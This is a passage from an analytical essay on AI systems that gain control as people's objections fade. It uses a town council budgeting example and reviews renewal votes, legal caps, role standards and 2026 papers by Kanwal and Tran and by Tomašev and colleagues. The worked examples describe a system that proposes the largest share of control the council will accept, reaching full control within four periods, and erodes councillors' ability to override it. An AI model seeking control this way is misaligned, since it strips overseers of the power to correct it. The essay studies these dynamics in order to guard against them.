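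In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use Pettigrew's proposal to criticise systems that learn only from past preferences, since these give future selves no weight. But a system that does give them weight also helps to create them. If it counts future selves who no longer mind, it has the same incentive to produce them as it has under final reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that nobody knows how to set the weights, and that splitting a life into separate selves ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person.

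A council is less unified over time than a person, because enough elections will replace all its members. Carol could fairly ask why Ana's first-year complaints should restrict her. Requiring Carol to keep an override, which she can ignore, is easier to justify than requiring her to use it.

### Asking people which changes they would accept

Alice could have given her assistant a more useful instruction, such as to refuse her junk food when she is tired or upset but to obey her if her doctor says her health has improved. This is a preference about how her preferences may change. Carroll and colleagues say that their model can express such preferences only indirectly, because a person in a given condition scores states and actions. They suggest letting people also score the move from one condition to another, which could better capture people's autonomy.

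The councillors could do the same before they get used to the system. They might let it act on a weaker objection if outside auditors find that its budgets are good, but not merely because complaints have stopped or because nobody on the council can write a budget any more. In the earlier breakdown, public evidence explained one point of the fall in the penalty. Under these instructions, the system would therefore use a penalty of 9 and take 0.22 of the decisions, instead of the 0.33 it would take if it accepted the whole fall.

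Following such instructions requires knowing why the objection faded, which depends on the planted errors, audits and comparison groups described earlier. It also requires people to foresee what change will be like. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform people in ways they cannot assess beforehand. A nervous council might therefore forbid every change and preserve a mistaken fear, while an understaffed one might agree to anything.

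The instructions are less likely to make such a fear permanent if they specify which causes of a change count and leave its outcome open. Councillors who fear for the libraries need only agree that ten years of audited accounts should count as a reason to stop being afraid, without deciding now whether they still will be by then. They could also allow amendments that take effect only after the next election, so that a council could correct a mistake but couldn't drop the safeguard as soon as it lost interest.

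New members also need to answer, preferably on the day they join. Their answers will still differ from the first council's, because a person who grew up in a town with AI-written budgets has already partly adapted.

### Renewing consent while control can be taken back

Another approach is to let people change their minds but keep asking them. The system's authority over each spending category could lapse every two years unless the council voted to renew it. This wouldn't make a mistaken fear permanent, because councillors who had learned to trust the system could vote for renewal.

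It may not stop the drift, however, and the form of the vote affects how fast the system gains control. Suppose the system proposes a share each period, and the council can only accept it or go back to having no system. A councillor accepts if $2c \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda c^2$, so she will agree to a share of up to $4/\lambda$, twice what she would choose herself. A system that always proposed the largest share the council would accept would take 0.40, 0.50, 0.67 and then full control in the fourth period, with majority approval each time. If the councillors set the share themselves, they would start at 0.20 and give the system full control in the ninth period, as with the short-sighted system.

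Renewal also lets the council reverse each step. A scandal or an election might bring back the old objection, and councillors could then act on it if somebody could still write a budget. The council might maintain that skill by drafting one budget category itself each year, in rotation, and comparing the draft with the system's version before the vote. The comparison would also give members some evidence to vote on.

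Councillors may still renew out of habit, much as Claude Code users approve nearly all of its permission prompts. But voting once every two years on a whole category is more like reviewing a plan, and those users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. Authority should also end if the council does nothing, because inattention would count as consent if the contract continued until someone cancelled it.

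### Limits that do not rest on preferences

A designer or legislature could also limit the system's control independently of the preference model. Suppose a law limits the system's share to 0.40. The short-sighted system reaches the limit in the sixth period and stops there, whatever happens to the estimate. People keep adapting, and the penalty falls by a fifth each period until it drops below 2 in the eleventh. The law then maintains a restraint that no longer matches anyone's preferences, as it was meant to.

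It also means that nobody on the council has a reason of their own to defend the law, since every councillor would rather repeal it from the eleventh period on. A fixed limit can therefore outlast the objection inside the system and still be repealed because the councillors have adapted too. Requiring two successive councils to agree, or a vote by residents, would slow repeal, but it wouldn't help much if the whole town had adapted.

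The limit may also be wrong. If the right penalty is 1, a limit of 0.40 leaves the council 0.78 per period worse off than full control would, because of a fear it no longer has grounds for. Counting decisions is also crude, since the emergency reserve matters more than the choice of park benches.

Limiting the kind of power the system has would avoid much of this loss. A law that required a working override on every decision would hold the control share at zero while letting the system draft all ten budgets. The worked example assumes that the system needs unchecked control to produce its benefit of $2c$, but much of the saving on a parks budget probably comes from the drafting. If so, mistakenly keeping the override would waste only the staff and time needed to make it usable.

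Tomašev and colleagues point out that controlling a system takes both the ability to override it and the capacity to notice when to do so, and that over-reliance and flattery can erode that capacity. The law would therefore have to fund audits and trained officers as well as the override itself.

### Standards agreed for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that designers should make an AI system meet the standards that suit its social role, rather than treat preferences as the target, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. They sketch an ideal general assistant that resembles a good human one. It admits uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to her while helping her understand them, respects her values as well as her immediate requests, and refuses to harm others on her behalf.

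A town's finance officer already has a role like this. She drafts the budget, warns members about the risks and carries out what they decide. She doesn't gain the power to overrule them because they have stopped arguing with her. If the budgeting system followed the same standard, it would treat a fall in complaints as evidence about its drafts, not as a reason to assume more authority.

The negotiation could also give residents a say, which the preference model does not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over a model that copies protected stories, even though most users might enjoy it. Residents might similarly have a veto over any handover of the emergency reserve, even if all the councillors were content with it.

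According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant lets people's values change through acceptable forms of exploration, reflection, choice "or even drift", and avoids manipulating them. If a councillor gets used to losing the parks budget, the councillor's values have drifted, but this standard doesn't settle whether that drift is acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say society will have to decide such questions collectively.

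Roles also change as people get used to them. Once most towns have a budgeting system that nobody can overrule, people may come to see that as part of what a budgeting system is. This could happen especially quickly if developers taught the system the standard through people's judgements of good assistance and kept collecting new judgements, because the system would then re-infer the standard too. A written standard with a public procedure for changing it would drift more slowly, and residents would at least see when somebody proposed to loosen it. It could still preserve the first negotiators' mistakes, so it needs scheduled reviews.

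### Two proposals from 2026

*Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, proposes that a system should pursue people's well-being only within limits on how it may change them. It sets out five limits, whose effects on the council vary considerably.

"Bounded influence" restricts how far people's preferences may move from where they would have been under some baseline. If the baseline is no system and the largest permitted gap is 3, the penalty must stay at 7 or above. If people never regain their lost objection, the system would eventually have to give up all its control, since any share above zero lowers the penalty further. If they regain a quarter of it each period, the system could hold a share of about 0.21 indefinitely. This limit slows the fading most, but it depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say that in education the right comparison might be a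 human tutor, and they acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline where people's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. The limit also makes no exception for justified trust.

"Reflective endorsement" requires that people not regret the course of events when they look back from the end. This has the same weakness as final reward. Councillors whose penalty has fallen to 0.02 will regret nothing, so the takeover that made them content would meet the requirement.

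"Inner coherence" limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, such as a councillor's boredom with budgets and her belief in elected government. The system could reduce this conflict by making the work less dull. But the conflict would also end if she gave up the belief, and the formula would show the same improvement because it measures only disagreement between the layers.

"Epistemic integrity" forbids a system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate. This would help a councillor who has become resigned and wrongly thinks that appeals never succeed, at least if the system contributed to her mistake. It would not help with habituation, which can occur without any false belief.

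The remaining limit, "empowerment under uncertainty", comes closest to a restriction that doesn't rest on preferences. When a system is unsure what people want, it should favour actions that preserve their ability to shape their own future. Researchers often measure this ability by how strongly a person's actions affect the outcomes she can reach, and a council that cannot overrule anything would score badly. But the protection weakens as the system grows more confident, and it may be very confident about councillors who have given the same contented answers for ten years. A designer could respond by treating long exposure to the system as a source of uncertainty, however consistent the answers are.

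Kanwal and Tran do not test these limits on people or in simulation. They offer a mathematical sketch and leave open how to measure the distances, where to set the tolerances and which baseline to use.

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, worry about the opposite danger, that assistants will hold people to outdated values. They model people whose values move towards whatever their social environment currently rewards, while each person's assistant pulls her back towards its record of what she used to value. If the environment changes at a steady speed $v$, and social influence and random variation are left out, her values trail behind it by

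$$\text{lag} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{a}{q}\right)$$

where $w$ is how fast she learns from the environment, $a$ is how strongly the assistant pulls, and $q$ is how quickly it updates its record. With the paper's default values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, the assistant doubles her lag. If it updated five times as fast, it would add only a fifth.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated populations of 1,000 people with assistants. After a sudden change in what the environment rewarded, people took longer to recover when their assistants pulled harder, and the delay grew sharply if those assistants also updated slowly. People in the model use an assistant as long as it agrees with them, so they could keep relying on it even when neither matched what the environment now rewarded. They therefore recommend assistants that update quickly and pull less when a person is struggling to adapt.

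That advice favours re-inference, and it is sound if people ought to adapt to the change, which the model assumes. Suppose most towns have given their budgets to systems that they cannot overrule. A councillor who still wants an override would count as badly adapted, and the recommended assistant would discard her old objection to help her adapt. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their model cannot distinguish harmful change from useful change, and that an anchor in past preferences might protect people against, for example, an erosion of human rights. They tested the proposal only with equations and simulations, so it doesn't show how real people would respond. The simulated population also keeps the same members throughout, so it leaves out the slow replacement of people like Ana by people like Carol.

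The two proposals conflict less if a system treats different preferences differently. It could adapt quickly when residents want more benches and fewer flower beds, because a mistake there is easy to correct next year. It could allow only small changes to its estimate of how much control people want to keep, and only for reasons that people had accepted in advance. The boundary between these two kinds of preference will sometimes be unclear. A councillor who asks the system to stop sending her the draft parks budget may only want fewer emails, but if the system complies, she will also be less able to notice when she ought to overrule it.
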